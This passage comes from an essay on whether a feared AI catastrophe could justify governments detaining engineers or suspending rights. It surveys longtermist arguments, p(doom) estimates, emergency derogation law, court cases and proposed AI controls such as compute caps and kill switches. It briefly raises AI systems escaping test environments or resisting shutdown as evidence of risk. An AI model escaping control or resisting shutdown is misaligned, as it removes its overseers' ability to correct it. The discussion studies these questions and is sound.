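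A theory can avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities or by capping how valuable an outcome can be. But Beckstead and Thomas find that such theories, which they call timid, have strange results too. They can require extreme caution, and they can make the best choice depend on events in remote places that nobody can influence.

Requiring a one-point reduction has a similar flaw. It would let a government detain someone to cut the chance of a million deaths by one percentage point, which saves 10,000 lives in expectation, but not to cut the chance of extinction by 0.99 points, which saves about 81 million. The required reduction could shrink as the stakes rise, but if it shrank without limit, the government could again jail the cook.

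This flaw is easier to accept in a rule about rights than in a general theory of value. The rule limits only what the government may do to innocent people against their will. The government may still spend money, fund research and inspect companies to lower the chance of extinction by 0.99 points, or by one in a million. It would be foolish to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of extinction when setting a research budget, and the government can account for it there without jailing anyone.

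### Whether high stakes weaken constraints

Many people feel that constraints must give way when the whole future is at stake, and an argument by Greaves and MacAskill may seem to support this. They hold that a person ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, no serious constraint is involved, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They think the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend charitable money or which career to choose, meet these conditions. If so, people ought to do what is nearly best for the far future in those decisions.

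A government cannot use this argument to jail the engineers, because it applies only to actions that no serious constraint forbids. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view would justify the guillotine, even if the French Revolution had good long-term results. They find something close to absolutism more plausible for such serious wrongs, and they think another option would almost always do a similar amount of good.

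A 2019 version of the argument relied on a stronger principle, that when the stakes are high, constraints tend to be insignificant in comparison. This principle would help the government much more. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that it is false, using an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think they should free him at once, no matter how many viewers are enjoying the match. Yet if enjoyment adds up, with enough viewers it would be better overall to leave him there. So the amount of good at stake does not always settle what we ought to do.

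The cook's case resembles Jones's. If the government locks her up, she loses her freedom, and the chance of dying falls by one in a million for each of the 8.2 billion people alive, about the same reduction as from skipping a 35-mile bicycle ride. If small benefits to many people can't outweigh a great loss to one, the government has to let her go. The engineers are in a weaker position, because detaining them might lower everyone's chance of dying by several percentage points, which is not a small benefit to anyone.

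This defense of the cook depends on discounting each person's benefit by its probability. Someone could reply that if detaining her does prevent extinction, the benefit to each person is a life. Greaves and MacAskill also think the defense proves too much. A British man who chose to fight in the Second World War hardly changed any other individual's chances, yet he may have been obliged to fight because so much was at stake. Forcing such a sacrifice on someone else is a further step, though governments take it when they conscript soldiers. Karri Heikkinen agrees that the stronger principle conflicts with limits on adding up small benefits, but thinks longtermists would do better to argue against those limits than to try to accommodate them.

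Charlotte Unruh objects even to the weaker version of the argument, on the grounds that people have only a limited duty to help others and need not always do what is best. The essay *in defense of stakes sensitivity* replies that if someone could save a drowning person by pressing a button that sends a robot lifeguard, it would be indecent to refuse merely because one prefers to support music. This is a good reply where helping requires no sacrifice. But when a government jails an engineer, the burden falls on the engineer, and the essay itself stresses that the weaker principle is compatible with absolute constraints.

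### How other dangers change the sum

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that preventing an extinction threat can be less valuable when extinction is likely, though people who think it likely usually conclude the opposite. If humanity survives one danger but many others remain, it will probably not survive for long, so escaping the first is worth less.

His simplest model assumes that every century of human life has the same value *v*, that the risk of extinction *r* is the same in every century, and that every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the world is then:

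*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

The expected value of the future is only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 percent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent per century.

Now suppose that a measure lowers the risk in this century only. If humanity survives the century, the century and whatever follows are together worth *v* ÷ *r*. Lowering the risk by *d* therefore gains *d* × *v* ÷ *r*, which is smaller when the background risk *r* is higher. For the cook, *d* is one in a million, and *v* could be ten billion lives per century. Detaining her would save ten million lives in expectation if the background risk were 0.1 percent, but only 50,000 if it were 20 percent.

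That is far below the 100 million in the table but still well above 1,000, so Thorstad's result doesn't protect the cook. It weakens arguments that rest on huge numbers of future people, but not the argument of a government that counts only people alive today.

The result also depends on how the value of each century and the level of risk change over time. If later centuries are more valuable than this one, preventing extinction gains more, though often not astronomically more. In the simplest model, cutting the risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth 0.1 centuries. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the same cut is worth half of the present century. Thorstad finds a much bigger change if the risk later falls because humanity is passing through what Carl Sagan called a time of perils. If the risk stays at 20 percent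 for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent, the cut is worth 16 centuries. If the perils last for fifty centuries, it is worth about 0.1 again, because humanity is very unlikely to survive them.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will soon fall so far. He thinks people who expect humanity to become wiser give too little detail. The economic writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about extinction fear new technology.

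He sets aside an important possibility, that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other danger. Someone who expects this can still claim that surviving the next few decades is enormously valuable. But such an authority could also be the permanent despotism that makes emergency powers dangerous. And anyone who gives even a 1 percent chance to a safe future of 10^14 lives must estimate the expected gain from jailing the cook at about a million lives, so the argument from future generations is hard to eliminate completely.

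### Estimates of extinction from AI

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner 2026) collects several estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put it at 99.99 percent, Elon Musk at around 20 percent, and Amodei at 10 to 25 percent. In August 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said 10 to 20 percent, but added that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another founder, also considers any figure a wild guess, and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

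Other warnings from 2026 are harder to compare. In a November essay that also covered threats to infrastructure and livelihoods, the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic warned of a 50 percent risk to humanity by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon but gives no number.

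Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. As Scribner notes, "doom" can mean that everyone dies, that civilization collapses or that people lose control of society. Some estimates cover only the period up to 2030, while others have no end date. In a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 percent. That is close to Hinton's figure, but a catastrophe could kill many thousands of people without coming near extinction.

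But much of the disagreement is real. People who work on AI safety tend to give high estimates of the probability of catastrophe, though many of them chose the field because they were already worried. The heads of AI companies also give high estimates while continuing to build AI. The most confident skeptics often decline to give a number, so a list of published estimates probably makes experts look more worried than they are.

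### What a claim can rest on when experts disagree

Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and another at 0.001 percent, and that jailing the engineers would halve that chance. The detentions would save 410 million lives in expectation on the first estimate and 41,000 on the second. Both figures are far above a threshold of 1,000 lives, so both experts would have to approve of the detentions. This is a bad rule for deciding whom to jail, because it makes no difference which expert is right even though one estimate is ten thousand times the other.

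If the threshold is a reduction of at least one percentage point, the detentions meet it by the first expert's estimate of five points but not by the second's estimate of 0.0005. The government could average the experts' estimates of the risk, but the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary mean of 10 percent and 0.001 percent is about 5 percent, while the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same way at any size, is 0.1 percent. A government that wanted to jail someone could make its estimate fifty times as high by choosing the ordinary mean.

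Relying on a single expert would be no better. If the highest estimate counts, one sufficiently alarmed researcher can put everyone's liberty in question, while using the lowest lets one stubborn skeptic block protection against a danger everyone else sees.

The government also needs to know how much jailing these forty people would reduce the risk, and P(doom) doesn't measure that. It usually covers every AI company in the world, often with no time limit. Even a very high P(doom) may not justify jailing them if rivals would soon build the same system.

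Experts who disagree about p(doom) can still agree about a particular project by examining whether its system has escaped from a test environment, whether its builders can shut it down, and whether anyone else could finish it. A skeptic who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction might change his mind about this system after reading the test records. If he and the more worried expert both conclude that the detentions would prevent a substantial chance of catastrophe, their disagreement about AI in general no longer matters much.

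Graver wrongs have a higher threshold, and they should also require broader agreement about the risk. Convincing only the worried expert may be enough to order a short pause in training, since the company can resume work and the government can pay for the delay. To lock people up, the government should also be able to convince well-informed skeptics who have seen the evidence and have nothing to gain from the project.

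## What human rights treaties allow in an emergency, and what they never allow

The diplomats who drafted the main human rights treaties after the Second World War needed a threshold that judges could apply. They agreed that a state may suspend some rights when an emergency threatens "the life of the nation", but may never suspend certain others, however bad the emergency is.

The treaty with the widest membership is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966. Its Article 4 lets a state derogate from some of its duties. The drafters argued for years about whether to include it. According to *The Administration of Justice During States of Emergency*, a UN training manual for judges and lawyers, Britain wanted the clause because it feared that a state at war would otherwise treat the whole treaty as suspended. In 1950, Chile proposed deleting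 it, arguing that its vague wording would permit "every kind of abuse". France answered that the treaty needed a list of rights that no dictator could suspend, and that the clause should contain it.

### Derogating step by step

Suppose an armed group is bombing railway stations, and the government wants to hold suspects for two weeks before bringing them to a judge. The Covenant normally requires that suspects be brought to a judge promptly, so the government has to derogate from that requirement.

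Two documents explain in detail what a state must do in an emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, wrote *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). Another group of experts drafted what became the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) at a meeting in Siracusa, Sicily. Neither document is binding, but courts and governments often rely on them.

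Before a state can suspend rights, a danger must first threaten the life of the nation. Under the Siracusa Principles, it must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. The danger must also be actual or imminent, and economic difficulties alone are not enough. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that even a war doesn't qualify unless it threatens the life of the nation.

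An emergency can justify derogation even if nobody intended the danger. Since 2015, European governments have derogated over a pandemic, an energy shortage and a natural disaster, as well as over terrorism and an attempted coup, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Derogation Powers and Continuing States of Emergency under the ECHR*. The law is therefore broader than Benbaji's defense of Walzer, which requires a murderous enemy. But the UN Human Rights Committee thinks governments can generally handle a natural disaster or major industrial accident without derogating, by using ordinary limitations on movement and assembly. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 101 states declared an emergency in the first half of 2020 and 79 did not.

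The government must then officially proclaim the emergency, following a procedure already set out in national law. Orend also wanted a government in a supreme emergency to declare its intentions publicly, though he considered this a matter of prudence. The Covenant's requirement protects everyone else, because it lets people find out which powers the government has taken and gives parliament and the courts a specific decision to challenge.

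Next, the government has to justify each measure separately, because even a genuine emergency doesn't make everything officials do lawful. Article 4 permits only what the situation "strictly" requires. If the police can question a suspect properly in four days, they may not hold him for fourteen. If the group operates only in the north, the government will struggle to justify the same detentions in the south. If ordinary policing would stop the bombings, the government may not derogate at all. Under the Siracusa Principles, a state may not impose a measure merely because of "an apprehension of potential danger", and the government's own view of what is necessary is not conclusive.

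The government also may not pick suspects solely by race, color, sex, language, religion or social origin. This list omits national origin and political opinion, which the Covenant's general ban on discrimination includes. Detaining only foreigners would therefore not automatically break this rule, but the government would still have to show why the emergency required the distinction. Britain could not do so in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009).

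A derogation suspends duties under one treaty and leaves the state's other duties in place. The Convention against Torture does not allow exceptional circumstances, including war, to justify torture. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, which almost every state has joined, has no derogation clause. A state remains bound by peremptory norms, rules of international law so basic that states cannot set them aside even by agreement. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that no emergency can justify breaking them, for example by taking hostages, imposing collective punishment or detaining people arbitrarily.

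The government must immediately tell the other member states, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why. The Committee complains that many notices are too brief, and that it has sometimes learned of an emergency only by chance, while reading a state's routine report.

Once the danger has passed, the government must end the derogation and notify the other states again. The Siracusa Principles also call for a review of the lasting effects and compensation for people who suffered injustice. This is similar to requiring the hiker to pay for the furniture he burned, but it covers fewer losses. A state can lawfully detain an innocent man under a derogation, so he may have suffered no injustice in the legal sense and may get nothing.

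### Regional treaties and the rights that no state may suspend

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) grew out of an early draft of the Covenant's clause and is very similar. Article 27 of the American Convention on Human Rights (1969) applies to an emergency that threatens "the independence or security of a State Party". This sounds easier to meet, since a fairly small crisis can threaten a state's security. On the other hand, the American Convention has by far the longest list of non-derogable rights:

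| Right | Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 | American Convention, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | Yes, except for deaths from lawful acts of war | Yes |
| Freedom from torture and inhuman treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No punishment under retroactive criminal law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognition as a person before the law | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
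| Freedom of conscience and religion | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| No prison for failing to fulfill a contract | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Family rights, children's rights, a name, a nationality | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Taking part in government | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Court protection for the rights above | Not listed, but the UN Human Rights Committee requires it | Not listed | Yes |

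States that have joined certain additional protocols also may not bring back the death penalty in an emergency. States that have joined another European protocol may not try a person twice for the same offense, even in an emergency.

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) has no derogation clause. In a case against Chad, the African Commission, which monitors the Charter, concluded that a state may not derogate from it, even during a civil war. But the Charter is not necessarily the strictest treaty, because several of its articles protect rights only within limits set by national law. Without a derogation clause, a desperate government can either break the treaty openly or interpret its ordinary limitations broadly enough to cover what it wants to do, and that interpretation may outlast the emergency.

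Some non-derogable rights still have limits. No state may suspend freedom of religion, but the Covenant lets states limit public worship at any time for reasons such as health, so a government can close churches during an epidemic without derogating. The right to life is also non-derogable, yet police may shoot an attacker if nothing less will save his victim. Freedom from torture has no such exceptions. Rights can also be listed as non-derogable for reasons other than their importance. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, the ban on jailing people who can't fulfill a contract is included because no emergency could make jailing them necessary.

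None of the three lists includes freedom from arbitrary detention. The Committee fills much of this gap by interpretation. It argues that prisoners are not safe from torture if no judge can reach them, so the right to have a court decide promptly whether a detention is lawful must remain in force during any derogation. This is a good argument, although it reads into the treaty something the drafters left out. The Siracusa Principles are more specific. Officials must record every detention and where it happens, may not hold anyone indefinitely, and may not keep a prisoner from family, friends or a lawyer for longer than a few days. An independent tribunal must regularly review the case of anyone held without charge.

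### What counts as an emergency: *Lawless v Ireland*

Under these rules a state can still detain people without trial. The European Court of Human Rights allowed it in the first case it decided, brought by Gerry Lawless. He had admitted joining the Irish Republican Army (IRA) at 20, according to the Council of Europe, the organization behind the European Convention. Irish police arrested him in July 1957 as he was about to board a ship for England. The government held him without charge until December, mostly in a military camp with about 120 other men.

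In 1961 the Court found that the detention was contrary to the ordinary right to liberty, because nobody had brought Lawless before a judge. But Ireland had derogated, so the Court had to decide whether there was an emergency. It defined one as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency which affects the whole population" and threatens the organized life of the community. The authoritative French text of the judgment also requires the danger to be imminent, as *The Administration of Justice During States of Emergency* points out.

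The Court thought the situation in Ireland met this definition. A secret army was operating in the country, its raids into Northern Ireland endangered relations with Britain, and its attacks had been increasing since the previous autumn. The Court's standard is much lower than Walzer's. Ireland's public institutions were working more or less normally, as the Court noted, and nobody expected the IRA to massacre or enslave the Irish.

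The Court also accepted that detention without trial was strictly required. Ordinary courts could not convict IRA members, partly because people feared them. The Court gave weight to the safeguards too. Parliament could cancel the emergency powers at any time. A commission of two judges and an army officer reviewed the case of any detainee who asked, and the government had to release him if the commission favored release. The government had also publicly promised to free any detainee who undertook to obey the law. Lawless refused this offer in August, accepted a version of it in December, and was freed the next day. He lost his case and received no compensation.

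### An invented emergency: the *Greek Case*

On April 21, 1967, Greek colonels seized power a few weeks before an election. They suspended much of the constitution and derogated from the European Convention, saying they had saved the country from a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against them before the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before the Court did.

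The Commission made the definition from *Lawless* more precise. It required an emergency to be actual or imminent, to affect the whole nation, to threaten the organized life of the community, and to be so exceptional that the ordinary restrictions in the Convention were plainly inadequate. The Court has since accepted a crisis in a single region, such as Northern Ireland.

The investigators' report, *Denmark v Greece I*, shows why the colonels' evidence did not meet this test. The main left-wing party had won 24.4 percent of the vote in 1958 but only 11.8 percent in 1964. All the parties were preparing normally for the election. The government produced a letter that supposedly tied two leading politicians, Georgios Papandreou and his son Andreas, to a conspiracy in the army, but the letter was a forgery, as an Athens tribunal had already found. Of five street demonstrations in Athens that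 April, only two had led to violence.

The investigators found that many Greeks had been anxious about the future of their political institutions. Newspaper reports of a speech by Andreas Papandreou, accurate or not, had added to this anxiety. But widespread fear of an emergency does not prove that there is one. In 1969 the Commission concluded that no public emergency had justified the derogation, and in *Resolution DH (70) 1* (1970) the Council of Europe's member governments agreed that Greece had violated the Convention. Greece had by then announced its withdrawal from the Council, and the colonels stayed in power until 1974. During the drafting of the Covenant, Chile's delegate had remarked that its text concerns the life of the nation, not of the government or the state.

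International judges seldom reject an emergency outright. They give governments wide discretion, which lawyers call a wide margin of appreciation, because governments are closer to events. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) lists Northern Ireland, southeastern Turkey, Britain after September 11, 2001 and Turkey after the 2016 coup attempt among the emergencies that the Court has accepted. The Court rejected Armenia's claim of an emergency because the government could not show that violent demonstrations after an election had threatened the life of the nation.

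The Court has also never required an emergency to be temporary, and the one in Northern Ireland lasted for many years. The Court is usually stricter about particular measures than about whether an emergency exists, and it becomes stricter as an emergency subsides. In 2018 it accepted that the attempted coup in Turkey had created an emergency, but held that this did not justify keeping Mehmet Hasan Altan, a Turkish journalist and academic, in jail after Turkey's own Constitutional Court had found his detention unlawful.

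### Threatening torture to save a child: *Gäfgen v Germany*

When a right is absolute, a court doesn't have to ask whether there was an emergency. In September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped and suffocated an eleven-year-old boy, Jakob von Metzler. He then demanded a million euros from the boy's parents and was arrested after he collected it. The police believed Jakob might still be alive, cold and without food. Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain and to inflict it if he still refused to talk. After about ten minutes of threats, Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body.

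In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that Germany had violated the ban on inhuman treatment when police officers threatened Gäfgen with treatment that would have been torture if carried out. The judges accepted that the officers had wanted to save a child's life, but held that this made no difference because the ban allows no exceptions and no weighing of interests. Gäfgen stayed in prison for murder because he had confessed again at his trial.

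A German court had already convicted Daschner and the officer but gave them only suspended fines, an outcome close to Walzer's account of dirty hands. The European Court thought the punishment far too light to deter others.

The legal scholar Steven Greer objects that the judges considered only one of the two people whose absolute rights were at stake. Jakob also had a right not to suffer inhuman treatment, and the police believed he was suffering it at that moment. Greer thinks that if the police can protect only one of two people with the same absolute right, the police may choose the innocent child. The German jurist Winfried Brugger had similarly argued before the kidnapping that the state must weigh the victim's dignity against the attacker's.

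The usual reply is that the state's two duties differ, because its officials must never torture anyone but have to take only reasonable and lawful steps to stop private people from doing so. This describes the law correctly, but it draws the deontologist's distinction between doing harm and allowing it, and a threshold deontologist would ask why that distinction should hold however high the stakes are. The facts of the case give a more modest reason for caution, because the police were fairly sure they could save the boy's life when he was already dead.

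### Shooting down a hijacked airliner

In January 2003 a man in a stolen motor glider circled the bank towers of Frankfurt and threatened to crash into one. He landed safely, but the incident and the September 11 attacks led the German parliament to pass a law on hijacked aircraft. The law let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if the hijackers intended to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. A group of frequent flyers, mostly lawyers, challenged the law.

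In February 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down hijacked planes, partly because the constitution restricts what the armed forces may do inside Germany. In the more famous part of the ruling, which concerns human dignity, the judges held that a state which deliberately kills innocent passengers to save people on the ground treats those passengers as mere objects. They rejected the arguments that passengers accept this risk when they board or become part of the weapon. They also held that the passengers' lives deserve the same protection however little time they have left. But shooting down a plane carrying only hijackers would not violate the hijackers' dignity, the judges found, because they brought it on themselves and could stop at any time.

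The claim that the state uses the passengers as objects is the weak point, since shooting down the plane would work just as well if they were not on board. Holding fire also saves none of them if the plane is certain to crash. Many people find this decisive. In Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror* (2015), a pilot shoots down an airliner carrying 164 people that is heading for a stadium of 70,000, and the audience votes on whether he is guilty. After German television showed a film of the play in 2016, about 87 percent of viewers who voted acquitted him.

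The judges pointed out that a real minister would have only minutes to decide, with poor information about what was happening in the cabin. The hijackers might be bluffing, or the passengers might overpower them. The play removes most of this doubt. Such uncertainty is a strong reason to demand very good evidence, but it doesn't explain why the state must not shoot down the plane when the evidence is overwhelming.

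The judgment is also narrower than people often assume. The judges declined to decide whether people may have a duty to sacrifice their lives when this is the only way to save the political community from attackers who mean to destroy it, because, they said, the law did not deal with such attacks. They also did not rule on whether a pilot or minister who shot down a plane anyway would be guilty of a crime. In 2007 the defense minister, Franz Josef Jung, announced that he would order a plane shot down regardless, citing an emergency above the law.

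### Israel's interrogation judgment

For years, interrogators from Israel's General Security Service shook suspects violently, deprived them of sleep, and tied them for hours in painful positions on small, tilted chairs, with sacks over their heads and loud music playing. A government commission had approved "moderate" physical pressure in 1987, relying on the necessity defense in criminal law, which protects someone who commits what would otherwise be a crime in order to prevent serious harm. The government told the Supreme Court that these methods had prevented bombings.

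In September 1999 the Court ruled the methods unlawful. Its president, Aharon Barak, accepted that an interrogator in a "ticking bomb" case might have a necessity defense if charged. But the defense covers one person's reaction to an unexpected event, so a government cannot use it as a general power to instruct interrogators in advance. To give interrogators that power, Israel's parliament would have to pass a law that satisfied the country's basic law on human dignity.

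Barak also thought that a bomb could count as an imminent danger even if it would not explode for days or perhaps weeks, provided that it was certain to explode and there was no other way to prevent it. This is close to the last-chance test, but it applies only to a danger that is hardly in doubt.

The judgment appears to keep the rule against torture intact while allowing for a desperate case. An interrogator who breaks the rule does so at his own risk, as Walzer's leader does. This arrangement works only if interrogators actually risk punishment. The Public Committee against Torture in Israel, which brought the case, says that people filed more than a thousand complaints about interrogators between 2001 and 2018 and that prosecutors charged nobody. If interrogators can expect not to be charged, the necessity defense gives them much the same assurance as permission in advance. The defense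 also conflicts with the Convention against Torture, which Israel has joined. A plea of necessity appeals to exceptional circumstances, and the convention does not accept these as a justification for torture.

### Nuclear weapons and the survival of a state

The courts in Germany, Israel and Strasbourg dealt with threats to particular people. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, considered a threat to a whole state. The UN General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

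Some states argued that nuclear weapons violate the right to life, which is non-derogable. The judges agreed that this right continues in wartime, but they held that the laws of war determine which killings are arbitrary. A state can therefore bomb an enemy's arms factory without suspending the right to life. The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers and avoid unnecessary suffering, and the judges concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate these rules. But they could not say definitively whether using them would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defense, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie with his casting vote. Three of the seven who voted against it did so because they thought nuclear weapons are always unlawful.

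Critics object that the Court confused the law on when a state may fight with the law on how it may fight, which binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. If a state's desperation could loosen the rules about killing civilians, a losing aggressor might claim the looser rules too, since governments usually find it easy to believe that they are defending themselves.

Like Walzer, the judges thought that ordinary rules might give way when the survival of a political community is at stake, but not for a lesser aim such as winning a war sooner. But Walzer holds that a leader in a supreme emergency should break the rules and that doing so remains a crime, while the judges neither permitted the act nor forbade it. They also considered only whether the state survives, while Walzer asks what will happen to its people. A small country that a tolerant neighbor is about to absorb might fall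 within the Court's extreme case, but it would not be in a supreme emergency by Walzer's standard. The opinion concerns nuclear weapons and self-defense, so it gives no support to a government that wants to torture a prisoner or suspend its own citizens' rights.

Bedjaoui denied that the Court had left open the possibility that using nuclear weapons could be lawful. In a separate declaration, he wrote that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival above everything else, especially the survival of humanity.

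## Which AI controls would need a derogation, and whether a feared catastrophe could justify one

Before suspending rights to prevent an AI catastrophe, a government should check whether it needs to. Human rights treaties let states limit many rights at any time, and most of the controls that AI safety researchers have proposed would probably qualify as such limits.

### The proposed controls

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer one of the most detailed proposals, a draft treaty of fifteen articles, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would plausibly kill everyone.

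Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 required. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a facility open to inspection. Governments would ban research that brings superintelligence closer, interview researchers, track where they work and punish those who break the ban. If a country went ahead anyway, others could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers.

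Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, proposes a similar worldwide cap and would require companies to show that a large system is safe before they build it. He also wants a "kill switch", tested in regular drills, that lets regulators quickly halt development or withdraw a model.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered a much more intrusive measure, which he calls preventive policing. In 2019 he set out the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which is roughly that some future invention will probably devastate civilization unless governments become far better at controlling what people and states do. If the invention let almost anyone destroy a city, the police would have to intercept every person who started preparing to use it. Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious.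 He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. He also mentions jailing people in advance if unreliable signs suggest more than a 1 percent chance that they will destroy a city.

Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". That is fair, since he describes what it would take to survive a catastrophic invention and does not decide whether those measures would be justified. But someone convinced that AI is such an invention could easily turn his description into a recommendation.

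This table classifies the main controls under the European Convention, whose court has decided many of the relevant cases:

| Control | Main right affected | Legal class |
|---|---|---|
| License or ban large training runs | Property | Ordinary limitation |
| Inspect data centers | Privacy of business premises | Ordinary limitation |
| Monitor AI chips | Property | Ordinary limitation |
| Ban the publication of some research | Freedom of expression | Ordinary limitation, if the ban is narrow and clear |
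| Monitor particular researchers' communications | Privacy | Ordinary limitation, with independent oversight |
| Seize a data center | Property | Ordinary limitation, normally with compensation |
| Record everyone all the time | Privacy | Derogation, which would probably fail |
| Detain engineers without trial | Liberty | Derogation |
| Punish engineers for work that was legal when they did it | No retroactive punishment | Never permitted |
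| Kill engineers to stop a project | Life | Never permitted, unless they are about to use deadly violence |

The classification describes what human rights law requires of a government, which may differ from what a court would order. The United States has ratified the Covenant but declared that its courts cannot apply it directly. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Neither country is a party to the European Convention.

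### Whether ordinary limitations are enough

Licensing and inspection are the easiest controls to defend. The Covenant does not protect property, and the European Convention lets states control how people use it in the general interest. Governments already supervise dangerous businesses closely. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and bars meat producers from slaughtering animals unless an inspector is on site. Seizing a data center takes more from the owner, so the government would normally have to compensate them.

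A publication ban is harder to defend. A limitation has to be lawful, which means among other things that people can find out in advance what the law forbids. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change the boundary of restricted research immediately, for up to thirty days, before the governing council approves the change, so a researcher who posts a paper could break a rule made the day before. The ban would also cover teaching and funding. A ban on publishing one specific method, such as a way to train powerful models on scattered home computers, would be much easier to justify than a ban on a broad field whose boundary can change.

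Secrecy of this kind has a precedent, but its legality is doubtful. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen working alone, produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violated freedom of speech.

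Whether surveillance needs a derogation depends on how many people the government watches and who supervises it. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security, but required independent authorization and supervision, and found the British system inadequate. A necklace that records every conversation in every home goes far beyond what the Court accepted. It would also be unnecessary while advanced AI requires thousands of specialized chips, because a government can monitor the chips instead.

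That may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 59,000 chips today would need one chip ten years from now (3^10 ≈ 59,000). Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider doubtful in practice and morally undesirable. This is one of their reasons for restricting research. If they are right, a government that rejects moderate controls now may later find that only drastic ones would work.

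Detention without trial is different because the European Convention lists every ground on which a state may detain someone. One ground is preventing the spread of infectious disease, so if Sandin's farmers might carry the virus, a government could probably isolate them without derogating. The list has no similar ground for detaining people because they know how to build a dangerous machine.

But the government could make the dangerous work a crime. Parliament could ban unlicensed training runs, and if the forty engineers carried on, the police could arrest them and a court could try them. The engineers would know in advance what was banned, and a judge would hear their side. This is close to what Scher and colleagues want. They expect superintelligence to be catastrophic and would go as far as military strikes, yet none of their fifteen articles provides for detention without trial. They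 suggest that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Such a law could apply only to what researchers do after it takes effect.

A government that wanted to shoot engineers to stop them training an AI model would have to show that this was absolutely necessary to protect someone from unlawful violence, and training a model is not violence in the ordinary sense. Courts also consider how officials let the danger develop. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three IRA members who they believed were about to detonate a car bomb. The three were unarmed and had no detonator with them. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed they had to shoot, but still found a violation of the right to life, by ten votes to nine, partly because the authorities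 could have stopped the three at the border.

Most of the proposed controls therefore need no derogation, though this is less certain for research bans. This greatly weakens the argument for overriding rights, because a government can first try licensing, inspection and prosecution.

Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. Controls that last that long also ought to rest on ordinary law, because a derogation is supposed to be temporary. But an ordinary limitation on rights has no built-in end and requires no notice to other countries. A research ban that is proportionate for five years might not be proportionate after thirty, so somebody would have to keep checking whether it still is.

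### Whether a disaster that has not begun can threaten the life of the nation

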